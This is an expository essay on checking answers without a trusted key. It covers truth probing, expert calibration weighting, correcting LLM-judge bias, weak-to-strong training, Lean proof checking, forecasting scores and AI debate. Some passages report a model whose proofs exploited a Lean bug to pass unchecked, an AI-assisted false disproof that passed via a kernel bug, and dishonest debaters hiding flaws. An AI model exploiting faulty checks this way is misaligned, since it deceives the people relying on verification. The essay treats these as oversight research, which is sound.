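Before Barry Marshall's experiment in 1984, nearly all doctors would have agreed that excess acid causes most stomach ulcers, that bacteria can't live in the stomach, and that antibiotics don't cure ulcers. All three claims are false. A model trained only on text from before the experiment could label all three true without contradiction. Each label would be easy to predict from the other two, because anyone who accepted one claim usually accepted the rest. If the model gave a probability of 95% that a doctor would accept a claim and 5% that a doctor would accept its denial, the two would add up to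 1, as contrast-consistent search requires. Labeling all three claims false would be just as consistent, but a model trained on the medical journals of the time would give those labels a much lower probability.

False beliefs eventually conflict with the facts, as a defender of coherence could point out, but a model can detect the conflict only if somebody has written those facts down.

The labels for TruthfulQA were mostly right even though its questions are about popular misconceptions, but this may only show that a model can produce correct labels when its training text includes corrections. The people who wrote the questions already knew that the beliefs were mistaken, and so did many of the authors whose work the model was trained on. A model can learn both the misconception and its correction from such text, but only the misconception if nobody has corrected it yet. Shrivastava and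 colleagues name false human beliefs that are consistent and noticeable as a likely reason for these methods to fail.

A model that knows more than we do could represent both the truth and an informed opinion that differs from it. Suppose we have 1,000 claims, and the model can work out that informed people are wrong about 50 of them. The labels that match the truth and the labels that match informed opinion agree on the other 950. Both sets are consistent, and which one scores higher depends on how predictable the model finds the 50 labels on which they differ, so a small difference in how often it has seen each way of thinking could decide the result. If we then checked a sample of the winning labels against what we know, the informed-opinion labels would pass without an error, while the true labels would appear to be wrong about one claim in twenty.

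## Using questions with known answers as an anchor

A sample of known answers can mislead in this way, but it is still usually the best evidence about a source. If Roxanne had compared her gauge with a dipstick even once, she would have learned more about it than she did from weeks of reading the needle. We can do the same with experts and language models by asking calibration questions, whose answers we already know, and trusting a respondent's other answers according to how well they did. This assumes that they are about as reliable on the questions we can't check as on the ones we can.

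### How a layperson can choose an expert

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a layperson who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and knows too little to judge who is right. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the layperson could use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, what other experts think of them, their possible biases, and their track records.

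A layperson usually can't assess the arguments, but may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other never does. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater knowledge, although a well-coached speaker can give the same impression. Agreement and qualifications depend on the opinions of other experts. A degree shows that the people who teach a subject think the student has learned it, which won't reassure anyone who doubts the whole subject. Bias can be easier to spot. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This is a good reason to be wary of company-funded studies, but it doesn't show which drugs work.

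Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, but marking an expert's past answers seems to require the very knowledge a layperson lacks. Goldman answers that a question can be hard for a layperson at one time and easy at another. In 2000, an ordinary person could not work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, a layperson has good reason to trust the astronomer's next prediction without understanding the calculations.

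Track records can still mislead if experts choose their own questions. Huang points out in *Track Records* that a top scientist may look worse than others because they attempt only very difficult problems. Suppose a specialist gets 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones right, and a general doctor gets 90% and 50% right. If nine in ten of the specialist's cases are hard and nine in ten of the general doctor's are easy, the specialist is right 72.5% of the time overall and the general doctor 86%.

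Huang's main result is that even perfectly known track records can make a group less accurate. Simulated scientists estimated how often a biased coin lands heads. Each saw their own tosses, and everyone could see how accurate the others' predictions had been. When scientists also adopted some of the opinions of those with the best records, they became less accurate overall than when they worked alone. The scientists whose opinions were most in demand were also less likely to be the most accurate, because the group settled too early on the views of a few. This is a good argument for measuring experts before they copy each other, but not against comparing people who work separately.

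### Weighting experts by their scores

One way to make track records comparable is to ask everyone the same questions. The mathematician Roger Cooke based a method called the classical model on this idea and described it in the 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Researchers have used it to assess the risks of volcanoes and nuclear power stations, among other things.

Each expert answers questions about quantities by giving three numbers, which they should think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Some of the questions are the ones the study aims to answer. The rest, often about ten, are calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know, or will soon know, but the experts don't.

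The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is

1 − F(2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)),

where N is the number of calibration questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in interval *i*, pᵢ is the share that should have, and F is the chi-squared distribution function with three degrees of freedom. The sum measures the mismatch between the two sets of shares. The score is roughly the chance that an expert whose probabilities were right would have a mismatch at least this large through bad luck.

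Suppose Ida, Jon and Max each answer 20 calibration questions. Ida's intervals contain one, nine, nine and one of the true values, which are exactly the expected numbers, so she scores 1. Jon's contain three, seven, seven and three, and he scores about 0.10. Max's contain five each, so half the true values fall outside the ranges he gave a 90% chance of containing them, and he scores about 0.0001.

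An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also has an information score. For each question, this is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the share of a broad background range that interval *i* takes up. If the background range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores about 0.23, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15.

An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their average information score, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off. If Ida typically gives wider ranges and Jon and Max give narrower ones, their weights are about 0.23, 0.12 and 0.0001. Ida's opinion makes up about two thirds of the combined answer and Jon's about one third, while Max's hardly counts. If Max had nine friends who shared his opinions, their agreement would count as a sign of knowledge under cultural consensus theory,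 but Cooke's method would give all ten almost no weight.

These weights may not beat a simple average. The organisers usually choose the cut-off that makes the combined answer score best on the calibration questions, so testing the method on those same questions overstates its accuracy. In 2008 the decision scientist Robert Clemen questioned whether the weights still beat a simple average on questions that hadn't been used to set them.

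Abigail Colson and Cooke examined this in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), using 33 studies. They set the experts' weights with 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Weighting by performance did better than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. But they scored each method by multiplying its calibration by its information, and performance weighting did better because its answers were about twice as informative. Its calibration was somewhat worse than that of equal weighting, so someone who mainly wants to avoid being surprised could reasonably prefer equal weighting.

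### Correcting the marks of a judge model

Researchers can also use calibration questions to correct a judge model's marks. These marks tend to be too high for weaker models that make the same mistakes as the judge, and Kim and colleagues found especially large inflation for some models from the judge's own company.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that using a judge's answers as the key can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Models A and B also get those 80 right, and of the remaining 20, A gets five right and B gets 15. Model A shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, so it scores 95% against the judge's key. Model B shares only five, so it scores 85%. Their true scores are 85% for A and 95% for B.

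This can happen even when the judge is highly accurate. If a judge gives the right verdict on 90% of a model's answers, the model's score can still be ten points too high or too low. Without further information, we can be sure of ranking two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points.

If people mark some of the answers themselves, they can measure the judge's mistakes and correct for them. The true-pass rate is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and the false-pass rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes. Then

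true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate).

Suppose a judge with a true-pass rate of 0.95 and a false-pass rate of 0.40 passes 70% of a model's answers. The share of answers that are right is (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 55%. As a check, if 545 of 1,000 answers are right, the judge passes about 518 of those and 182 of the 455 wrong ones, which makes 700.

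The pass rates must come from the same model's answers. If the developer had measured the judge on a different model, whose mistakes the judge didn't share, the false-pass rate might have been only 0.10, and the formula would have given about 71%. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using true labels to calibrate each pair of model and judge separately.

The corrected estimate can also be less precise than one that ignores the judge. Suppose people mark 100 answers chosen at random, and this judge marks as many as we like. An estimate from the 100 human marks alone would typically be off by about five percentage points. The corrected estimate would typically be off by 6.7 points, because the formula divides any error in the measured pass rates by 0.55.

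There are better ways to combine the two sets of marks. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, with a newer method called prediction-powered inference. The newer method takes the judge's overall pass rate and subtracts the average amount by which the judge overrated the answers that people also marked. In the example, this reduces the typical error to 4.3 points. A tuned version, which relies more on the judge the better its verdicts track the human marks, lowers it to 4.0. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough data, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the 1978 correction.

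All of these methods are right on average if there is enough data. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a little bias in exchange for less random error. They use the human marks to work out a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates and keep the estimate within it. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%. Treating answers separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when there were few human marks.

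Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a model is safe enough. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit on the model's failure rate into a limit on the rate at which the judge fails its answers. The judge in the example fails 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If the model may be wrong at most 25% of the time, the new limit is 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.25, or about 19%. A developer who used 25% as the limit for the judge's verdicts could approve a model that was wrong more than a third of the time. The test lowers the limit further to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. In the paper's experiments, this uncertainty made every practical method noticeably worse than a test given the exact error rates, and with a poor judge, the paper's test did worse than using the human marks alone.

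### How many true labels a judge can save

In the running example, the tuned method makes 100 human marks as informative as about 156. Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of saving. Let *b* be the model's true score, and let *a* be the share of its answers on which the judge gives the right verdict. If

0.5 ≤ a ≤ b,

no unbiased method can make the human marks worth more than twice their number, however many answers the judge marks. "Unbiased" means that the method gives the right score on average. The theorem also assumes that every mark is a pass or a fail and that people mark a random sample.

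Dorner and colleagues describe this as a limit on judges that are no more accurate than the model they mark. That is exactly right for yes-or-no questions when the judge's own answers serve as the key. With four options, a judge can answer wrongly and still give the right verdict, because it will reject any wrong answer that differs from its own. A judge could therefore be less accurate than the model and still have *a* greater than *b*, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also may not apply if checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

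Even a judge whose verdicts are right 90% of the time may save little human marking. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. A judge that passed every answer would be right 90% of the time but useless. A better judge with the same accuracy might fail all 100 wrong answers and another 100 that were right. Since only half the answers it fails are wrong, people still have to check them, and the judge makes 100 human marks as useful as 180 would be without it.

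Dorner and colleagues show that, for prediction-powered inference, the maximum saving in labels rises from a factor of two to a factor of four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it marks. But in their experiments with pass-or-fail marks, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models marked a much weaker one, Llama-2-7B. It stayed below two when GPT-4 marked Llama-3-70B, although GPT-4 was the stronger model. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts helped somewhat. Halving the number of labels is still valuable if each one takes an expert an hour, but the developer still needs an expert to provide the rest.

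### When the judge doesn't know the answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether a judge model can mark answers to questions it can't answer itself. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers and marked six models' replies. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, then gave judge models pairs of replies, one right and one wrong, and asked which was right. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human experts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

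| | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer as reference | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Expert's answer as reference | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Giving GPT-4o the expert's answer to the questions it got wrong raised agreement on them from 0.30 to 0.83, so most of the problem was that it lacked the right answer, rather than that these questions were harder to mark. Using its own answer as the reference on these questions was worse than using none, because it then marked other models against its own mistake.

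The other four judges also did better with the experts' answers, and the small Qwen 2.5 7B with an expert's answer could outperform GPT-4o without one. Whether an answer is correct seems to matter more than whether a person wrote it. When people checked GPT-4o's answers and kept only the right ones, those answers worked nearly as well as the experts' (0.61 against 0.69, averaged over the judges). Experts can therefore save time by checking a model's answers instead of writing their own.

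These are older models. Stronger ones can answer more of the questions, but the problem remains for harder questions. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports another example, from law, in which a judge model's marks on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber differed substantially from the human examiners'.

### Teaching a model from weaker or easier labels

Known answers can also help train a model on questions that people can't reliably mark. For this to work, the model has to do better than the labels it learns from, and there is good evidence that it sometimes can.

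In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model as a stand-in for a human teacher. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured the student's success as

(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score),

where the ceiling is the score of the same large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

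With a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on a range of language tasks. When the researchers changed the training to let GPT-4 keep its own confident answers where they differed from the teacher's, it recovered nearly 80%. But when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, models usually recovered only about 10%.

A student model can beat its teacher because it has already learned much of what it needs from its training text, and the labels mostly show it which task to do. If the teacher's mistakes are random, the correct pattern is the easiest one for the student to learn, but the student can also learn a mistake that the teacher always makes on the same kind of question. Consistent with this, Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that students gained more from teachers that were less similar to them. Burns and colleagues warned that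 strong models may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's, because they learn so much about people from their training text.

Another approach is to use only correct labels, but on easier questions. Peter Hase and colleagues tried this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), with questions ranging from primary-school science to university level. Models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Labels for hard questions cost more and contain more mistakes, so training on easy questions was sometimes the better choice even when only the hard ones mattered. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Zhiqing Sun and colleagues trained a model to score solutions to easier maths problems, then used its scores to improve answers to harder ones.

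More recent tests are less encouraging. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on questions where something else stood out more than truth, and the methods that struggled included some trained on easy questions with correct labels. The earlier successes may therefore be partly due to test questions in which little besides truth could explain the labels.

### Whether reliability carries over

All these methods assume that a respondent's performance on known questions is some evidence of how well they will do on unknown ones. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) gives an extreme example. It half-seriously suggests that someone who doesn't know economics could find a good economist by looking for those who believed that people had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture when that was still a fringe view. That view is now probably the accepted one, so those economists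 may be good at identifying the truth. But they may also just like fringe views, and we would need to know how many false ones they believed at the time.

The assumption is much safer within one field. Results for Cooke's method show that experts' scores on some calibration questions help predict their performance on others. In a 2021 study, Cooke and colleagues shuffled experts' answers at random within each panel and found that the real differences between experts were far too large to be due to luck.

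Correcting a judge's pass rate with error rates measured on known questions is less safe when the unknown questions are harder, as they usually are. Suppose a judge's false-pass rate is 20% on the easy questions a developer uses to measure it, but 60% on the hard questions. If the judge passes 70% of the hard answers and its true-pass rate is 95% on both sets, the correction estimates that about 67% of the hard answers are right, when only about 29% are. Marking more easy questions would make this estimate more precise without removing the bias. Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest that such a difference in false-pass rates is realistic, since GPT-4o was a far worse judge of the questions it couldn't answer.

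The statistical methods avoid this problem by assuming that people mark a random sample of the same answers the judge marks. For specialised questions, a developer can meet this assumption by picking some at random and paying experts to settle all of them, however hard. If the experts skip the ones they find too difficult, the problem returns. Sorting questions by difficulty helps only if every group, including the hardest, contains some questions with known answers.

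Nobody can take such a sample from questions that no one can answer yet, so the calibration questions must be ones that people have already settled. Those questions can't distinguish a model that gives true answers from one that repeats informed opinion. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, none of the 50 that informed people get wrong could be used as a calibration question until somebody discovered the mistake.

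## Proof, experiment and later events as checks

People usually discover that an accepted answer is wrong by testing it against something other than opinion, as Barry Marshall did when he swallowed *Helicobacter pylori* to test whether it caused gastritis. Mathematicians can look for a proof, doctors can run a trial, and forecasters can wait for the outcome. These checks still require someone's judgement, though usually on a narrower question than the original.

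### Checking a proof without trusting its author

If a stranger tells you that 8,051 is 83 times 97, you can multiply the two numbers yourself, so it doesn't matter whether the stranger is honest or how they found them. A proof written in a formal language can also be checked without trusting its source. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a proof spells out every step, and each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. One rule, for example, lets a proof conclude "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A small program called the kernel checks each step, and for this rule it confirms that the proof has already established both "A" and "if A then B".

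According to Lean's manual, the kernel only checks proofs. Other programs, including AI models, can search for a proof, but their mistakes can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. A proof that passes can therefore be trusted even if the model that found it is unreliable and failed ten thousand times first.

Lean's kernel checks that a proof derives a statement from the definitions it uses and Lean's axioms. Users still have to look for gaps, because Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. The usual tick can appear next to a theorem even if an earlier result it relies on has such a gap, but listing the axioms the theorem depends on reveals this.

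The Lean manual recommends a stricter tool called comparator for proofs from untrusted sources, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. A trusted person first writes a file that states the theorem without proving it. The prover submits its proof separately, and comparator checks that the statement is unchanged, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that several independently written kernels accept it.

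Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. It was invalid, but it passed Lean's kernel because of a bug that, according to the release notes for Lean (2026), could be used to prove any statement. skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developer's account. An ordinary proof would not have triggered the bug, because exploiting it meant bypassing the part of Lean that normally screens definitions. The disproof also passed an out-of-date version of nanoda, a separately written checker, but only through a second, unrelated bug. Checkers, like voters, add less when they copy each other. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design.

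The developers fixed the kernel bug an hour after someone reported it. In September, they fixed three more that people had found by using AI to attack the kernel (Lean, 2026).

### Whether the theorem says what was meant

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

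That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody will be able to prove the false version. A statement that is too easy is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous curve over a range such as 0 to 1 has a highest point. A careless translation might say instead that for every point on the curve, some point is at least as high, which is true of any curve because every point is as high as itself.

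Lean's arithmetic can also change what a statement means, because for natural numbers 2 − 3 equals 0 and dividing by zero gives 0. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on 13 versions of five popular sets of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the program proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that a theorem's assumptions contradicted each other. These figures don't give an error rate, because many of the other warnings may be false alarms and some versions are copies of others.

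The same gap appeared when OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. About 45% came with Lean code. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one had a sign error and the other two used its construction (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code, and the kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign. Buzzard looked at thirty of the manuscripts and found seven relevant, but only one of those seven had a Lean check (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026).

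Even a paper with Lean code may have an unchecked main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had never said it proved more.

A dispute about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is also about the statement of the theorem. OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists, which is part of a Millennium Prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit argues that the theorem proved in Lean establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem excludes. Woit isn't disputing the proof, so the kernel can't settle the question, and someone has to compare the theorem with the wording of the prize problem.

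The Lean proof may also differ from the proof in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example:

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

This is true because the left side equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model returned a correct proof instead, and the kernel accepted it. A user could easily have concluded that the original argument was sound.

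They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest estimate in the Lean code requires five. The Lean code still proves the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean version, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check that step separately.

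*M2F* (2026) relies on human experts rather than another model to compare the formal statement with the original, because models can share the same blind spots. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* also says that its statements need human verification.

Checking a proof by computer can save people a great deal of work. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but Anthropic's formal proof of it runs to 13 million lines, and Buzzard had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores to check it.

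Other statements are much longer. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, and its statement in Lean depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all of the most complicated definitions, and he thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that a system from the company Axiom proved it. The proof is good evidence here because the theorem says the list is complete, so a wrongly defined group would probably leave a real one missing and make the theorem false. A proof would be poor evidence for the theorem about the highest point, because the mistake there made the theorem easier to prove.

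### Waiting for the event

A forecast needs no expert to mark it once everyone can see what happened. The Brier score, where lower is better, also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain. If she writes 70%, she scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, so she expects

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, writing any other number raises her expected score, which is worse. At 90% or 50%, she expects 0.25. Unlike reciprocal scoring, this rule gives her no reason to guess what other forecasters will say.

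One dry day doesn't prove the forecaster wrong, however. We need many forecasts to judge her, and somebody has to decide what counts as the event, which was the difficulty with Zelenskyy's suit.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allows a good comparison of informed opinion with later events. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction, and experts in subjects such as AI and climate. They forecast when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard that AI systems reached in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Those forecasts have Brier scores, where lower is better, of about 0.95 and 0.84. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

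Both groups also underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. A single mistaken belief about how fast AI was improving could explain all four errors, so they are not independent. Still, anyone who had used the consensus as an answer key in 2022 would have marked the right answers as unlikely.

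The experts didn't do better on everything. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still didn't beat a simple algorithm that assumed current trends would continue.

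The main drawback of this check is delay. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have been settled so far, and some of the rest concern the year 2100. Participants' accuracy on the settled questions was also almost unrelated to their views on long-term risks, so their accuracy doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

AI forecasters also have to wait for their results. ForecastBench, which compares them with people, ranks a system on its main leaderboard 50 days after the system submits its forecasts. In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

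### Experiments and confirmed diagnoses

Doctors can sometimes run an experiment instead of waiting for later events. In 1988, Marshall and colleagues reported a trial of 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the bacterium Helicobacter pylori. Within a year, ulcers returned in 84% of the patients who still had the bacterium after treatment, but in only 21% of those who had got rid of it. The trial was much better evidence than another survey of doctors, because whether an ulcer returns doesn't depend on whether doctors believe acid causes ulcers. It still left some things to judgement, such as whether patients elsewhere would respond the same way.

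A confirmed diagnosis can serve as an answer key for both doctors and AI systems. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* that October, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, it reports 80% for the system and 47% for the physicians. Scoring against the physicians' majority answers would probably have hidden this difference.

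The journal's cases are unusual because someone eventually found out what was wrong. Many patients get better or move away before anyone does, so confirmed cases can give a misleading picture of a doctor or a test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people have a tumour, and a scan flags 100 people, of whom 40 have one. If surgeons take samples only from those 100, they will find 40 tumours, and the scan will seem to have caught every one. It missed ten, but nobody will know unless doctors follow up the other 900 people, which takes years and costs far more than the original scan.

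### Checks that wrong answers can pass

Most automatic checks, such as tests of computer code, are weaker than Lean's kernel. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out what happens when a model keeps trying until an answer passes such a check. If the model gets a question right with probability *p*, the chance that the accepted answer is right approaches

τp / (τp + f(1 − p)),

where τ is the true-pass rate and *f* is the false-pass rate.

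Suppose a check passes every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right 20% of the time, 71% of the answers that pass are right. If the model is right 1% of the time, only 9% are. The same check is much less useful on hard questions, where people need it most. Lean's kernel accepts almost no invalid proofs, so almost every proof that passes is valid, even if the model rarely finds one.

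Wrong answers also pass more often when they come from stronger models. Iyengar compared 17 models on a set of programming problems, using a larger set of tests than the original to identify the wrong programs. Of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, 1.5% had passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is probably because weak models write programs that fail in obvious ways, while stronger models' mistakes show up only in rare cases.

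The stronger model's accepted programs can still be more reliable, despite its higher false-pass rate. Suppose it gets 900 of 1,000 programs right and the weak model gets 100 right. With these false-pass rates, about 31 of the stronger model's 931 accepted programs are wrong, or 3%, compared with about 12% of the weak model's. Harder work could reverse this. If the stronger model got only 100 of 1,000 programs right and its false-pass rate stayed at 31%, nearly three quarters of its accepted programs would be wrong.

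Judge models have similar trouble. On a set of maths problems, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Asking for nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers, but also from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. But extra verdicts helped on difficult science questions, because most judges rejected more of the wrong answers.

Rewarding a model for passing a faulty check can teach it to exploit the fault. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of the proof assistant Lean that let a proof appear to succeed without passing the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. At least three of the proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

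### Debate between models

Many hard questions can't be checked by running a program or waiting for an event. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. They hoped the argument would narrow to a point the judge could check.

Suppose Ann says that 1,024 numbers add up to 50,000, and Bea says they don't. The judge can add two numbers or look up a single one, but can't add the whole list. Ann states the total of each half, the judge checks that the two totals add up to 50,000, and Bea picks the half she thinks is wrong. They then split that half in the same way. After ten rounds, they are arguing about one number, and the judge looks it up. If a total is wrong, at least one of its two halves must be wrong too, so Bea can trace a mistake in Ann's total to a single number.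 If Ann's total is right, she can give correct totals in every round, and the judge's lookup will confirm the last one.

There is some evidence that debate helps in practice. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested it in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters had read and the judge hadn't. The debaters could quote passages, and a program checked that the quotations were genuine. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges.

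In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate consistently worked better than a single adviser randomly assigned a side to defend. It also worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information. Much of the benefit in the story experiments may therefore have come from the quotations, which were a kind of external check.

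Debate can fail even when one side is honest. Bea might know from a rough estimate that 50,000 is too high, but have no idea which half contains the mistake. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument whose flaw neither side can find. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which one side gives probabilities for the other's claims instead of having to find a definite error. They proved that an honest debater can win without needing much more computing power than the opponent, but only if the argument's conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

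The judge also needs a reliable way to check the final point. A debate in 1980 about whether bacteria cause ulcers might have come down to whether bacteria can live in the stomach. A judge who relied on a textbook would probably have chosen the wrong side, while one who examined stomach tissue, as Robin Warren had begun to do, would have seen the bacteria.

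## How keys for specialist tests are made and how often they are wrong

People who write specialist tests usually rely on what experts already believe. One expert writes a question and its answer, a few others review both, and that answer becomes the key.

Manrique and colleagues describe these steps in detail for their free-text and multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. Law students and the project's legal team wrote 1,084 questions. A legal assistant checked that each was clear and relevant, a specialist in that area of law edited it, sent it back or rejected it, and the two then decided together whether to accept it. They dropped 42 questions, and 971 of the remaining 1,042 needed at least one edit. Three specialists covered ten areas of law, and in most areas only one of them checked the answers. No second specialist judged the same questions independently, so we can't tell how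 often another lawyer would have chosen a different answer.

### Experts who answer before seeing the key

A reviewer can easily accept a plausible answer when it appears next to the question, so the experts who checked GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, answered each question before seeing the proposed answer. According to a 2023 paper by David Rein and colleagues, one expert wrote each question, a second answered it and suggested changes, and a third answered the revised version. Skilled people from other fields also tried to answer it, with access to the web.

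*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the outsiders chose the keyed answer 34% of the time, after spending more than half an hour per question on average, and the experts chose it 65% of the time. When an expert disagrees with the key, either may be wrong, so Rein and colleagues asked the experts afterwards. The experts' score rose to 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in hindsight. The other 26% could be gaps in the experts' knowledge or faults in the questions.

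GPQA Diamond, the subset that developers mostly use, has 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and each expert independently matches a right key 75% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. Both experts would match about 534 of the 950 right keys and probably none of the wrong ones. But if the wrong keys are common misconceptions that each expert shares 60% of the time, about 18 would remain, or 3% of the new set. Requiring both experts to match the key therefore removes an author's individual mistakes much better than misconceptions common in the field, and it also discards about 416 questions with right keys.

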